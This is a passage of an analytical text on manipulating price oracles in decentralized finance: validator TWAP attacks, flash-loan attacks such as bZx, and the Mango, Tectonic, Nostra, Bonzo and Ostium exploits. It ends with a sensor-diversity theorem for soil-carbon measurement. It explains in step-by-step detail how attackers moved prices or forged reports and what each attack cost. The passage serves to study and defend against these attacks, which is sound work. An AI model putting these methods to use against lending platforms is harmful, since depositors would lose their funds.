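An average price is expensive to manipulate because arbitrageurs can trade against a distorted price in the next block. A validator who assembles two blocks in a row can prevent this by pushing the price at the end of the first block and reversing the trade at the start of the second, before anyone else's transaction. The distorted price enters the average, and the validator loses only the trading fees. Mackinga and colleagues found that this makes manipulation orders of magnitude cheaper.

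The attack became easier to plan in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced its miners with validators. Validators learn at least six minutes ahead when they will produce a block, whereas nobody could know which miner would produce the next one. ChainSecurity calculated that a validator with about $35 million staked, then 0.15 per cent of the total, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. An attacker who can pass its first trade privately to another validator needs to control only the second block.

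Suppose A controls two such blocks and its contract reads an arithmetic average. A has to push the price to 22 times its normal level, which takes about $37 million. A flash loan can't supply this, because A must hold the position from one block to the next. But A gets almost all of the money back, so escaping the promise now costs about $47,000 in fees by Hernando-Veciana's formula, down from $6.7 million.

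However, A would need lucky timing, because its contract takes only one reading, at noon on a fixed day. A validator with 0.15 per cent of the stake has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting two successive blocks in the half hour before that. A borrower who can take out a loan on any day can wait until it gets two successive blocks.

Validators with more stake get more chances to move a price over several consecutive blocks. *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022) estimated that a validator with 1 per cent of the stake would get three blocks in a row about once every five months, and one with 10 per cent would get them 181 times a month. The effects of separate runs within the same averaging window also add up.

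The same analysis, from Uniswap's own developers, estimated how much money an attacker would need to shift a 30-minute geometric average by 20 per cent. For a large pool that trades ether against a dollar-backed token, the attacker would need about $710 billion with two consecutive blocks and $978 million with three. Adams and colleagues call the first sum infeasible and the second still prohibitive.

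Those sums are the capital an attacker needs, and the attacker gets most of it back. The pool charges 0.05 per cent, so the first trade in the three-block attack would cost about $490,000 in fees, and the reversal would cost no more than that. For a validator that could raise $978 million, k would therefore be less than $1 million. Adams and colleagues add that large validators would damage their own business by attacking, which would raise k.

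These estimates also depend on who has put money in the pool and at which prices. In Uniswap v3, each provider chooses the price range in which its money is available. Adams and colleagues calculated that adding about $1.2 million across a very wide range would raise the capital needed for the two-block attack by about $360 billion. But *Oracle Manipulation 101* points out that pushing a price through a range where nobody has placed money costs practically nothing. Providers can also withdraw their money, and they may have no interest in the contracts that rely on their pool.

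Some attackers don't need to control any blocks. If a token trades in only one pool, arbitrageurs have nowhere else to buy or sell it, so anyone can hold the price at a manipulated level long enough to move the average, then reverse the trade.

Adams and colleagues suggest limiting how far one recorded price can differ from the last. If the limit were a factor of about 2.5, an attacker would have to control the price for at least 30 blocks to shift the 30-minute average by 20 per cent. Even a validator with 30 per cent of the stake would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so in a given window.

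### The price of a slower reading

A longer average is harder to manipulate but slower to reflect real changes. Suppose the token has traded at $0.90 all morning and falls to $0.70 at 11:50. At noon, a 30-minute average is still about $0.83, so under the contract A owes B nothing, even though the token is well below $0.80 and nobody has cheated.

*ACon²* (2022) describes the same dilemma, in which a short window leaves the average open to manipulation and a long one makes it out of date. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) treats averaging as a mitigation whose value depends on the application. *Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026), a study of lending risk, lists delay and manipulation as separate risks of relying on oracles.

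A median over time is one possible compromise. An attacker has to distort the price for about half the window to move the median. But after a sudden fall, a plain median hardly moves until the new price has lasted for half the window, and then it jumps. It is also expensive to compute on a blockchain because the contract has to store many past prices.

*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a contract that estimates the median price without keeping the full history and combines estimates from two window lengths to reduce the delay. In tests on 4.13 million pool prices from January 2022 to September 2023, it reduced the average price error by 15.3 per cent and the delay by 49.3 per cent compared with a time-weighted average. A validator who controls enough of the window can still move the result.

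### Feeds with many reporters

Many contracts use a feed instead of pool prices. A feed is an oracle that combines several reporters' prices from exchanges outside the blockchain, often by taking the median. After Ethereum switched to validators, the lending platform Euler moved several of its markets from averaged pool prices to Chainlink, a network of such reporters, according to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*.

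If the reporters draw on many exchanges, distorting one small pool has little effect on the median. A has to either corrupt the reporters or trade on enough exchanges to shift most of their reports. Flash loans are of little use outside the blockchain. Controlling two successive blocks doesn't help either, since arbitrageurs on outside exchanges don't have to wait for a block.

But reporters can only report the prices they find. Werner and colleagues distinguish a manipulated oracle from an oracle that correctly supplies a manipulated price, and adding reporters protects mainly against a manipulated oracle. If A's token trades almost entirely in one $10 million pool, twenty honest reporters will all report $0.80 after A's purchase, so their median will also be $0.80. If the reporters take their readings at different times, A must hold the price for longer, but the cost still depends on the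 depth of that one market.

A correct report of a bad price can do great damage even when no attack has been shown. In November 2020 the token DAI, which is meant to be worth $1, rose to $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro for about 20 minutes. A feed that relied partly on Coinbase's prices reported a price of $1.23 to the lending platform Compound. Borrowers who owed DAI then appeared to owe too much for their collateral, and the platform's rules allowed liquidators to liquidate about $89 million of it. Werner and colleagues put the borrowers' cost at 23 per cent from the distorted price and another 5 per cent from the liquidators' discount.

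*ACon²* notes that Chainlink's operators have little interest in reporting prices for minor coins. A contract that depends on such a coin may have to read its price from a pool instead, and pools for minor coins are often small, which makes their prices cheaper to move.

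## Attacks that trade the price up or down

A borrower who raises the reported price of its collateral, even briefly, can take out a large loan, keep the money and abandon the collateral. Attackers have done this within a single transaction using flash loans, and over several minutes using their own capital.

### The second bZx attack

bZx was a lending and trading service on Ethereum. Among other things, it lent ether against sUSD, a token that tracks the dollar. Its code took the exchange rate between them from two markets, a Uniswap pool and a reserve on the exchange Kyber. On 18 February 2020 one ether bought 268.30 sUSD. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, reconstructed how an attacker changed that rate and profited from the change in one transaction:

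| Step | What the attacker did | What the code did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Took a flash loan of 7,500 ether from bZx. | bZx lent safely, since failure to repay would reverse the whole transaction. |
| 2 | Paid 540 ether for about 92,400 sUSD on Uniswap. | The pool applied its formula, and its rate fell to 106.05 sUSD per ether. |
| 3 | Paid 360 ether for about 63,600 sUSD on Kyber. | The reserve applied its own formula, and its rate fell to 108.44. |
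| 4 | Paid 3,517.86 ether for about 943,800 sUSD on Synthetix, a third market. | Synthetix sold at 268.30, the rate before the attack. |
| 5 | Deposited all 1,099,841 sUSD and borrowed 6,799.27 ether against it. | bZx read both rates, used the more cautious one and required collateral worth 1.5 times the loan. |
| 6 | Repaid the 7,500 ether and kept 2,381.41. | bZx received full repayment of the flash loan, so the transaction stood. |

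Steps 2 and 3 made sUSD scarce in the two markets that bZx read, so each sUSD appeared to be worth about two and a half times as much ether as before. Most of the collateral came from Synthetix, where the price had not moved.

At the distorted rate, the collateral seemed to be worth more than 10,000 ether, enough for the loan. At the old rate, it was worth 4,099 ether and would have supported a loan of only about 2,733. bZx's safety margin allowed for an overstatement of up to 50 per cent, but the attacker had overstated the price by nearly 150 per cent. Comparing two markets did not prevent the attack, because both were small enough for the attacker to move.

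The attacker, as the borrower, was the committing party. It had promised to repay 6,799 ether or forfeit the collateral, and forfeiting was cheaper. In the running example, A makes an honest-looking promise and then moves the price when payment is due, but the bZx borrower moved it before making the promise, so the promise was worthless from the moment the lender accepted it. The lenders lost 2,699.97 ether, and the attacker made a profit worth about $635,000.

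The attacker could have made more. Qin and colleagues used a program to search for the best amounts to spend at steps 2 and 3, which took about 13 milliseconds. A version of the attack that would have fitted into an Ethereum block at the time would have spent 1,174 ether on moving the two prices, instead of 900, and made a profit of 4,167 ether. The extra 274 ether would have raised the apparent value of all the sUSD in the collateral, including the large majority that came from Synthetix at the normal price.

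### What a flash loan changes

The lenders lost 318.6 ether more than the attacker gained. This difference is the trading loss, which arose because the attacker paid 900 ether on Uniswap and Kyber for sUSD worth only about 581 ether at the old rate. Bank Underground's *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes the transaction fee as the only cost of a flash loan. That is nearly true of the loan itself, but the attack also incurred the trading loss, which was more than 700 times the 0.42 ether fee. Without the flash loan, the attacker would have needed about 4,400 ether of its own, but the loan did not lower the price it paid for sUSD.

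An attacker can often recover most of its trading loss by reversing the purchase in the same transaction, as A could at noon. The bZx attacker did slightly better by using its 156,000 overpriced sUSD as collateral, in effect selling them to the lenders. As collateral, the tokens supported about 964 ether of the loan, whereas selling them back would have returned a little under 900 ether.

People use most flash loans for ordinary business. Qin and colleagues found 5,616 flash loans from the lender Aave between January and September 2020, used mainly for arbitrage and for liquidating other people's loans. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) describes a flash loan as a multiplier that still needs a weakness in a contract's code or business logic. It also warns that it would be hard to make contracts fully resistant to flash loans, because such contracts would have to reject large orders funded in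 other ways.

Because of flash loans, a counterparty can no longer assume the committing party is too poor to distort a market, at least when the whole attack fits into one transaction and earns enough to cover the trading loss.

Outsiders can use the same method against other people's promises. Harvest Finance ran vaults, which pool depositors' money, invest it and owe each depositor a share of the total. According to *FlashSyn* (2022), an attacker took flash loans of 18.3 million USDT and 50 million USDC, two tokens that track the dollar, on 26 October 2020. The attacker distorted the exchange rate that the vaults used to calculate the value of a share, and took $24 million by repeating a sequence of trades several times. The attack shows only that anyone with a flash loan, including a dishonest operator, could have manipulated the input. Harvest, which had made the commitment, had no part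 in the attack and so was not escaping its own promise.

### Buying the price over several minutes

An attacker needs some capital of its own to move a price feed that draws on outside exchanges, because flash loans cannot pay for purchases there.

One trader did this in October 2022 on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. The trader controlled two accounts there and used one to sell the other a large number of futures, contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO, a token Mango had issued. The trader then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle, and its price rose sharply.

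A trader could profit from holding both sides of the contract, even though one account lost whatever the other gained, because of how Mango handled profits and losses. It let customers borrow against profits they had not yet taken, and customers could abandon an account with a negative balance. If the accounts trade 400 million contracts at 4 cents each and the price then rises to 50 cents, the buying account shows a profit of $184 million and the selling account an equal loss. The trader borrowed about $110 million against the winning account and abandoned both.

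The trader had therefore made two commitments, to repay the winning account's loans and to cover the losing account's losses. If a stranger had owned the losing account, they would have had a strong reason to sell MNGO to push the price back down, or at least to complain. Because the trader held both accounts, the futures contract had no separate party who would lose if the price rose, as it normally would. US prosecutors later charged the trader.

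The attack on Mango was not a flash loan attack, although *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), which puts the loss at $117 million, lists it as one. The mistake matters because it suggests that a defence against flash loans would have saved the platform.

An attack of the same type hit Tectonic, the largest lending platform on the Cronos blockchain, on 30 August 2026. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs it from records Bitquery had copied before the chain's operators reversed most of the theft. The attacker deposited $5 million in real dollar tokens and borrowed all the platform had to lend of its own token, TONIC. The attacker then deposited the TONIC as collateral and borrowed it again, repeating this 98 times in one transaction, until the recorded collateral equaled about two thirds of all the TONIC in existence.

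Over the next seven minutes, the attacker borrowed another $1.4 million from Tectonic and used it to buy TONIC on the open market. The token's price rose almost 300-fold, and the platform's price feed followed in steps. A final call then emptied all nine of Tectonic's lending markets, taking $120.4 million. The whole attack lasted 11 minutes. It was not fully automated, since the attacker adjusted and resent one purchase after it failed.

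TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) puts the loss at $75 million, an early estimate, and the price rise at 100-fold. Bitquery found that the common estimate of about $75 million covered only the dollar tokens sent to one wallet. Cronos also gives a figure of $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).

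The committing party was again the borrower, and its promise was unlikely to bind it. Even if the attacker had lost both the $5 million deposit and the $1.4 million it spent on TONIC, it would have given up $6.4 million to take $120.4 million. The attacker had also borrowed the $1.4 million from Tectonic and never meant to repay it, so Tectonic's depositors paid for the TONIC purchases.

Three days earlier, according to TRM Labs, a price manipulation attack had taken $8.7 million from Moonwell, a lending platform on the Base blockchain. If the attacker borrowed against a token whose price had been inflated, as attackers on lending platforms usually do, the attacker too escaped their own promise to repay.

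### A market built for the attack

The attackers of Mango and Tectonic traded in existing markets, but the attacker of Nostra, a lending platform on the Starknet blockchain, created a new one. On 17 September 2026, Nostra disclosed that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against NSTR, the platform's own token. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) combines the findings of several investigators.

The attacker created a pool that traded NSTR against SolvBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin, and supplied about 1.5 SolvBTC and no NSTR, at prices far from NSTR's usual price. This reported liquidity was apparently enough for GeckoTerminal, a website that collects prices from pools, to start using the new pool as a reference for NSTR. A small purchase then moved the pool's price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

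Nostra took its prices from an oracle called Pragma, which already had an accurate quote from another source. About eleven minutes later the false quote of $99 arrived, and Pragma averaged the two, pricing NSTR, a token worth less than a cent, at about $49.50. One investigator calculated that the exchange rate behind the loan overstated NSTR's value about 8,306-fold, and that the collateral for the $3.5 million was worth about $421.

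Asymmetric Research notes that Pragma lets customers choose a median, a time-weighted average or a volume-weighted price. A median would not have helped here, since the median of two numbers is their average.

The borrower was again the committing party, and the manipulation cost very little. The attacker's main outlay was the 1.5 SolvBTC, worth very roughly $120,000 at the bitcoin price of a few weeks before, and someone who supplies a pool can normally withdraw most of that money later. The attack also took time to prepare, and one investigator traced the attacker's purchases of NSTR back to March and August, before the pool existed.

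Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. Nostra had also stopped lending against two other tokens in March 2025, after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and had admitted that it had no backup source.

### Why averages and outside feeds did not stop them

A time-averaged price or a feed from large outside exchanges would have defeated the bZx attack in the form it took. Both defences rely on other people trading against a false price, and an unpopular token may have too few such traders.

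YieldBlox, a lending platform on the Stellar blockchain, priced collateral using a volume-weighted average, in which each trade counts in proportion to its size. It accepted USTRY, a token backed by US Treasury bonds and worth about $1.06. According to Rekt's *Yieldblox*, less than a dollar's worth of USTRY changed hands in an hour on the market that supplied the price, and fewer than five tokens were on offer. In February 2026 an attacker made a trade there at $106.74. The security firm QuillAudits found that no other trade fell within the averaging window, so the average was the attacker's own price. The attacker deposited 13,003 USTRY, worth less than $14,000, and borrowed just over $1 million, then deposited another 140,000 USTRY and borrowed 61 million XLM, Stellar's currency. The lending code worked as intended, checking the loans against the reported value of the collateral.

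A time-weighted average at least forces an attacker to wait, though sometimes not for long. Suppose a platform uses a 30-minute average and lends up to 20 per cent of a token's reported value, the fraction Tectonic allowed for TONIC. A loan can exceed the token's real value only if the average is more than five times the real price. An attacker who multiplies the price by 300 needs to hold it there for only 24 seconds if the average is arithmetic, or about eight and a half minutes if it is geometric. The longer wait gives the platform some time to notice, but holding the price up isn't very difficult if nobody is selling.

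Other traders did notice the manipulation at Tectonic. In the 17 minutes around it, Bitquery counted 638 trades from 236 addresses in one TONIC pool, and only three were the attacker's. Most of the others appear to have come from automated traders. Together they traded $5.1 million, but did not bring the price back to normal before the attacker had emptied the platform. A 300-fold rise attracts buyers who hope the price will rise further, as well as sellers who think it is far too high.

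Outside feeds failed at Mango for the reason Werner and colleagues gave: the oracle correctly reported a manipulated price. Using more exchanges would have forced the trader to buy on more of them, but MNGO's market was so small that this would have cost little next to a $110 million loan. At Nostra, adding another source made the price less accurate, since the honest quote alone would have been accurate.

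The simplest warning sign in these cases was that the loans were large compared with the market for the collateral. TRM Labs reports that people traded about $306,000 of TONIC in the week before the attack, and only about $18,000 on the day before. Tectonic's users had posted just $26,000 of it as collateral in all of August. The $120.4 million loss was nearly 400 times the week's trading. NSTR's entire circulating supply was worth about $550,000, less than a sixth of what the attacker borrowed against a tiny part of it. No method of averaging can make it expensive to distort a market that small compared with tens of millions of dollars in loans.

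Mango, Tectonic and Nostra each accepted such a token as collateral, and each had issued the token itself. A platform wants people to have a use for its token, and accepting it as collateral gives them one. The depositors bear the loss if the price turns out to be false, and many of them may never have looked at the list of collateral.

### How common these attacks are

Chowdhary reports in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (2026) that the criminologist Tim Hall and the risk analyst Remo Stieger counted 254 successful attacks on decentralized finance between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $6.568 billion. Flash loans featured in 72 of the attacks (28 per cent), which took $1.211 billion (18 per cent of the losses). An earlier review, *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023), put flash loans' share of attacks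 at around half. Hall and Stieger's figure covers a longer period, and they searched more than 20 billion transactions on seven blockchains.

One study sorted flash loan attacks into those that manipulate a price feed and those that exploit a flaw in a contract's logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28 per cent of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55 per cent after that. This shift fits the earlier pattern in *Flash Crash for Cash*, which found that nine of the ten attacks it examined, all combining several services, used a flash loan to manipulate a price. After 2020, platforms had good reason to stop reading a pool's instantaneous price, and flash loans can do little against most other price sources.

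The percentages may make the shift look more regular than it is, because a few attacks caused most of the losses. Attacks that took at least $10 million made up more than 88 per cent of the total. The largest took $197 million, and another took $181 million by manipulating a platform's voting system. These two make up nearly a third of the total, so moving either to a different period or category would change the result noticeably.

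TRM Labs recorded 32 price manipulation attacks in 2026 up to and including Tectonic, more than in any previous full year. Its count includes attacks however they were funded, whereas Hall and Stieger's 72 cases include only those that used flash loans, which leaves out Mango. Price manipulation made up about one in eight hacks in 2026, compared with one in 17 in 2022, but its share of the stolen value stayed flat.

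The two sets of figures are compatible because flash loan attackers have turned towards logic flaws, while price manipulation has continued with money from other sources, often against smaller tokens. Better detection or a change in how analysts label attacks could also explain part of the rise.

All these rates are of limited use to somebody deciding whether to rely on a particular contract. They count attacks but not the contracts that attackers could have chosen, so they do not give the chance that a given contract will fail. A lending platform that accepts only ether and large dollar tokens faces a much smaller risk than one that also accepts its own token, so an average over both would be inaccurate for each.

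### Price attack or logic flaw

Analysts often disagree about how to classify an attack. TRM Labs ranks the attack on Cetus, an exchange that lost $223 million in May 2025, as the largest price manipulation on record. The security firm Zealynx, in *Flash loan attacks*, traces the same loss to an integer overflow, a bug in which a number grows too large for the space a program reserves for it.

One way to tell a logic flaw from a manipulated price is to ask whether the attack would have worked if every price the code read had been true. The November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer would have worked, so it exploited a logic flaw. Chan, Lam and Shipp explain in *How Flash Loans Amplified a Rounding Error into a $100+ Million Loss* that the attacker used flash loans to magnify a small rounding error in the exchange's older code.

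The first attack on bZx, three days before the one described above, also counts as a logic flaw, even though it moved a price sharply. The attacker put up 1,300 ether for a leveraged trade. bZx added 4,337.62 ether of its lenders' money and spent the whole sum in a small Uniswap pool on WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. It paid an average of 109.79 ether for each WBTC, up from a price of 36.55 before the trade. The attacker then sold WBTC borrowed elsewhere into the inflated pool. bZx's code contained a check that should have refused any trade that left an account owing more than it held, but according to Qin and colleagues, the contracts failed to invoke it properly. The price had not been manipulated when the trade began, and working code would have stopped the trade.

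The later bZx attack fails the test for a coding error, because the same code would have lent a safe amount if the prices had been true. Yet *Flash Crash for Cash* says that bZx was vulnerable because it used oracle prices without validating them, which does sound like a coding error. The complaint is reasonable, since a check that rejected any rate far from the last one would have blocked the loan. But the missing check would have mattered only if somebody moved the price, so a reader would have had to examine the two markets as well as the code to judge how dangerous the omission was.

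In some cases it is unclear whether the data or the code was at fault. In April 2025 an attacker got the lending platform Loopscale to overvalue certain tokens and borrowed $5.7 million in dollar tokens, plus 1,200 SOL, Solana's currency. Blockworks' *Loopscale loses $5.8M in oracle attack* quotes the founder of RateX, which issued the tokens, calling this an oracle attack. Loopscale said the fault was in how its own contracts priced the tokens. Both descriptions can be correct, since a contract that calculates a price from something an attacker can change has both a manipulable input and a faulty calculation.

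Voting attacks also fit these categories poorly. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* describes how an attacker can use a flash loan to borrow enough voting tokens to pass a proposal that gives the attacker the platform's money. The code counts the votes correctly, so the attack depends on a manipulated input. But the input isn't a price, so if the only categories are price feeds and logic flaws, the attack presumably counts as a logic flaw. The $181 million voting attack in Hall and Stieger's data accounts for 15 per cent of the total losses they record, so manipulated inputs of every type probably cause a larger share of losses than their price figures suggest.

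Large attacks can also have several causes. On 1 April 2026, an attacker took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift. The attacker had invented a token, put a few thousand dollars into a market for it, and traded with itself until the token had a price history near $1. Drift's oracles then treated the token as a real asset, and the false price determined how much the attacker could take against it. In TRM Labs' view, however, the critical failures were that the attacker had tricked people who held signing authority over the platform, and that a governance change had removed the delay before new decisions took effect.

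## False reports and altered facts

A deep market can make it too expensive for an attacker to move a price by trading. Depth gives no protection if the attacker can get a false report accepted without trading, or can alter the fact that an honest reporter then measures. The cost of moving the market is therefore only an upper limit on k, the cost of manipulating the input.

### A signature made of zeros

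Bonzo Lend is a lending platform on the Hedera blockchain. It took the price of a token called SAUCE from Supra, an oracle whose committees of reporters sign each price update. According to Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, anyone may submit an update to Supra's contract, which stores the new price if the update's proof passes a signature check. Bonzo Lend reads whatever price is stored.

On 11 July 2026 an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth about $3, and submitted an update that set the token's price about a trillion times too high. The update's signature was all zeros, but Supra's verifier, the code that checks signatures, accepted it. Eight seconds later the attacker borrowed 6.6 million USDC, and ten seconds after that 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a form of Hedera's own currency. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) puts the total at roughly $9.05 million. The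 false price lasted about 45 minutes, until Supra's next regular update replaced it.

BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) traces the failure to a missing check on the inputs to some otherwise correct mathematics. Supra uses BLS signatures, in which each signer has a secret number s. The signer publishes sG as a public key, where G is a point on a curve that everyone knows. To sign a message, the signer's software converts it into another point H and multiplies that by s, which gives the signature sH. The verifier does not know s, but it can use a function e, called a pairing, that has the property

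e(sH, G) = e(H, sG).

It therefore tests whether e(signature, G) equals e(H, public key). Without s, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this test for a normal key.

The attacker's update named committee number 2, which did not exist. The verifier's lookup returned a public key of zero when it should have returned an error, according to QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026). With a zero key and a zero signature, the two sides of the equation are equal whatever H is, much as 0 × 5 equals 7 × 0, so the check would have passed for any price the attacker chose.

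The borrower was again the committing party, and escaping its promise to repay cost it $3 of collateral and some transaction fees. Nobody had to trade SAUCE, and its market price never moved. Bonzo Lend's own contracts worked as designed, so an auditor who read only those would have found nothing wrong. Bonzo's bug bounty programme also excluded other companies' contracts, including Supra's verifier.

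### What a signature proves

Ostium lost $23.75 million four days later, and a working verifier would not have helped. Ostium is an exchange for perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date whose value follows an outside price, such as that of bitcoin or gold. A vault of depositors' money pays traders who win and collects from those who lose. Gold does not trade in blockchain pools, so Ostium uses a pull oracle. According to DeFiprime's *The Ostium Exploit*, programs called forwarders deliver a signed price report to the contract whenever a trade opens or closes.

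The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) summarizes Ostium's post-mortem of an attack on 15 July 2026. According to the post-mortem, the attacker used unauthorized access to the company's systems outside the blockchain to submit false bitcoin prices through forwarders that the contracts already recognized. The attacker tried the method on a 100 USDC position, made a profit of about 898 USDC, and then repeated it on a larger scale. Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts.

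The security firm Halborn describes the reported theft of a private key that let the attacker sign price reports dated in the future. The attacker opened a position at a false bitcoin price of $5,000 and closed it at the real price of about $60,000. Rekt's *Ostium* adds that the signatures traced back to an address on the contract's list of authorized signers.

Here the vault had promised to pay traders their profits, and the attacker made it pay when it owed nothing. B would do the same to A by pushing the pool's price below $0.80 when the token was really worth $0.85.

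A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed these exact figures and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the signer owned the key or that the figures are true. The date on a report is one of the signed figures, so someone who steals the key can also set the date.

The list of authorized keys also has to be right. In April 2026 a team auditing another platform reported a flaw in Money On Chain, whose contracts rely on the bitcoin price. Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* concludes that an attacker could have registered as an oracle and immediately published any bitcoin price. Checking that reports came from registered oracles would not have stopped this attack. Money On Chain's operators paused the platform.

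Requiring several signatures makes theft harder if the reporters keep their keys separately. When five of nine reporters must sign, a thief needs five keys, but one break-in may be enough to steal all nine if they are stored on one company's servers.

A thief who has the key can sign a bitcoin price of $5,000 as easily as one of $59,000. As with other manipulations that have a fixed cost, the parties therefore have to limit the total that one report can release.

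### Choosing among honest reports

A party may not need to forge anything if it can choose which genuine report the contract reads. Suppose A's contract takes its price from a pull feed instead of the pool, and accepts any signed report dated between noon and 12:05. The reporters sign a new price every second. The token trades at $0.79 for most of those five minutes but rises to $0.801 for a few seconds at 12:03. Nearly all of the 300 reports would make A pay, but A submits one of the few that show $0.801 and gets its $1 million back.

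Every report in this example is authentic and accurate. In the binding condition, k is practically zero for every price in the set of acceptable reports. The promise therefore binds only if A would have to pay even on the report that suits A best. B can likewise choose the report that suits B best, so if the token hovers around $0.80, the result depends on who submits first.

The value of this choice depends on how much the price moves while the window is open. If the price follows a random walk, its highest point will exceed its starting point by an average of about 0.8 times the standard deviation of its movement over the window. For a token with a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent over five minutes, that is about 0.24 per cent. An advantage of that size is worthless to A if the token is at $0.70, but may change the outcome if it is at $0.799. Over a five-hour window, the average advantage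 would be nearly eight times as large.

Leveraged traders can profit from much smaller differences. A trader who controls a position worth 100 times their stake gains 10 per cent of the stake from a price that is 0.1 per cent better. If the exchange lets them choose between the current price report and one from a few seconds ago, they can make that gain repeatedly with little risk.

The contract can remove the choice by accepting only the first report dated at or after noon. But the date alone does not show that a report was the first, because A could hold back an earlier one. If each report also carries the date of the previous report, the contract can require that previous date to be before noon, so that only one report qualifies. Somebody still has to submit that report, and A would prefer that nobody did, so B must be able to submit it. The contract also must not return A's deposit just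 because no report has arrived.

### Drying the soil

These precautions guard against false reports but not against source manipulation, in which somebody changes the fact itself before anyone measures it. Even an honest report then describes the altered fact.

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of carbon credits for soil. A buyer pays a landowner according to how much organic carbon the soil holds, but cannot check the amount independently. An instrument shines light on the soil and records the reflection, from which a statistical model estimates the carbon. Water absorbs some of the same light, so moisture distorts the estimate. Seven of the eight models that Song and colleagues tested gave higher estimates when the soil was drier. A landowner can therefore dry the site before the measurement and collect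 money for carbon that isn't there, without touching the instrument or bribing anyone.

Their model of the measurement is

Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + εᵢ.

Here Yᵢ is the reading of sensor i, θ is the true carbon content, s is the amount of manipulation, and εᵢ is random noise. The sensitivity αᵢ, which everyone knows in advance, measures how strongly sensor i responds to the manipulation.

Suppose the soil holds 20 grams of carbon per kilogram, and the landowner dries it by an amount s = 5. Ignoring noise, a sensor with a sensitivity of 1 reads 25, and one with a sensitivity of 0.4 reads 22. A buyer who pays for the average, 23.5, overpays the landowner by 17.5 per cent. But a buyer who knows the sensitivities can correct for the drying. The readings differ by 3, and each unit of drying makes them differ by 0.6, so s must be 5. Subtracting 5 from the first reading gives the true value of 20. If the soil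 had held 25 grams and nobody had dried it, both sensors would have read 25.

Now suppose both sensors have a sensitivity of 1. They both read 25 after the drying, as they would for untampered soil with 25 grams, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by calculation.

### The sensor-diversity theorem

Song and colleagues prove a general version of this example. They consider payment rules that use only the sensors' reports and never pay an honest landowner less for having more carbon. Such a rule can make honesty strictly the landowner's best choice if and only if the sensors do not all have the same sensitivity.

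If the sensitivities differ, the buyer can estimate s and θ separately, as in the example. Payment then depends on the estimate of θ, which drying does not change on average. A penalty that rises with the estimate of s makes drying unprofitable.

If every sensor has the same sensitivity α, drying a site by s produces the same reports as an undried site whose carbon content is higher by αs. The rule depends only on the reports, so it pays the same for both sites. Since it pays at least as much for an undried site with more carbon as for one with less, a landowner loses nothing by drying the site and normally gains. A rule could avoid this by paying less for higher readings, but then it would no longer pay for carbon.

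The proof assumes that manipulation costs the landowner nothing. If drying a field costs more than the extra credits are worth, the landowner will not do it, whatever the sensors are like. The theorem also covers only rules based on the reports, so an inspector or a moisture gauge outside the landowner's control could help even when the sensors are identical.

The result extends earlier work by Milionis and colleagues, which Song and colleagues describe as covering networks of physical devices whose signals take a limited number of values, such as low, medium and high. The earlier work also gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an honest source, but its proof lists every possible signal. The possible values of a continuous reading can't all be listed, so Song and colleagues instead use the equivalence between drying and richer soil.

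When sensors are noisy, the calculation is more accurate if their sensitivities differ more. If each sensor in the example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the calculated carbon content has an error of about 1.8. If the second sensor's sensitivity were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the error would be about 13, too large for the answer to be useful. The simple average of the readings has an error of only 0.7, but the landowner can raise the average at will.

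### Why agreement does not help

The buyer may also distrust the people who run the sensors. Peer prediction, a method for cases where nobody can check the truth, pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's. Song and colleagues use a version in which each reporter gives an estimate and a margin of error. If the others are honest and the landowner has not interfered, a reporter does best by being honest too.

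But these payments depend only on the differences between reports. If drying the soil adds 5 to every reading, the differences and the payments stay the same. The payments therefore give the reporters a reason to be truthful but leave the landowner's incentive to dry the soil unchanged.

Majority votes and medians fail when most readings shift together, because they protect only against a corrupt minority. If readings of 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22 each rise by 5, the median rises from 20 to 25. When sensors differ in sensitivity, removing outliers can make the result less accurate. If drying raises four readings to about 25 but a fifth sensor, which moisture barely affects, stays at 20, a filter that removes outliers would discard the most accurate reading.

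The same reasoning applies to reporters who all read A's small pool. If another reporter reads a separate market, A's purchase affects that report much less, at least until arbitrageurs trade between the two markets. The resulting gap between the reports shows that something is wrong.

### The test on European soil

Song and colleagues measured the noise and sensitivity of their eight models on 37,280 real soil samples from a European survey. The sensitivities, scaled so that the largest was 1, ranged down to 0.004, so the models were diverse enough for the theorem to apply. The least sensitive model was hard to fool mainly because it measured so little. It explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in carbon, so it would not be ideal to use alone.

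They then simulated manipulation strong enough to double the reading of the most sensitive model. These are some of the results:

| Rule for combining the readings | Overpayment under full manipulation | Average error with an honest landowner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average weighted by precision | 57% | 24% |
| Median | 55% | 28% |
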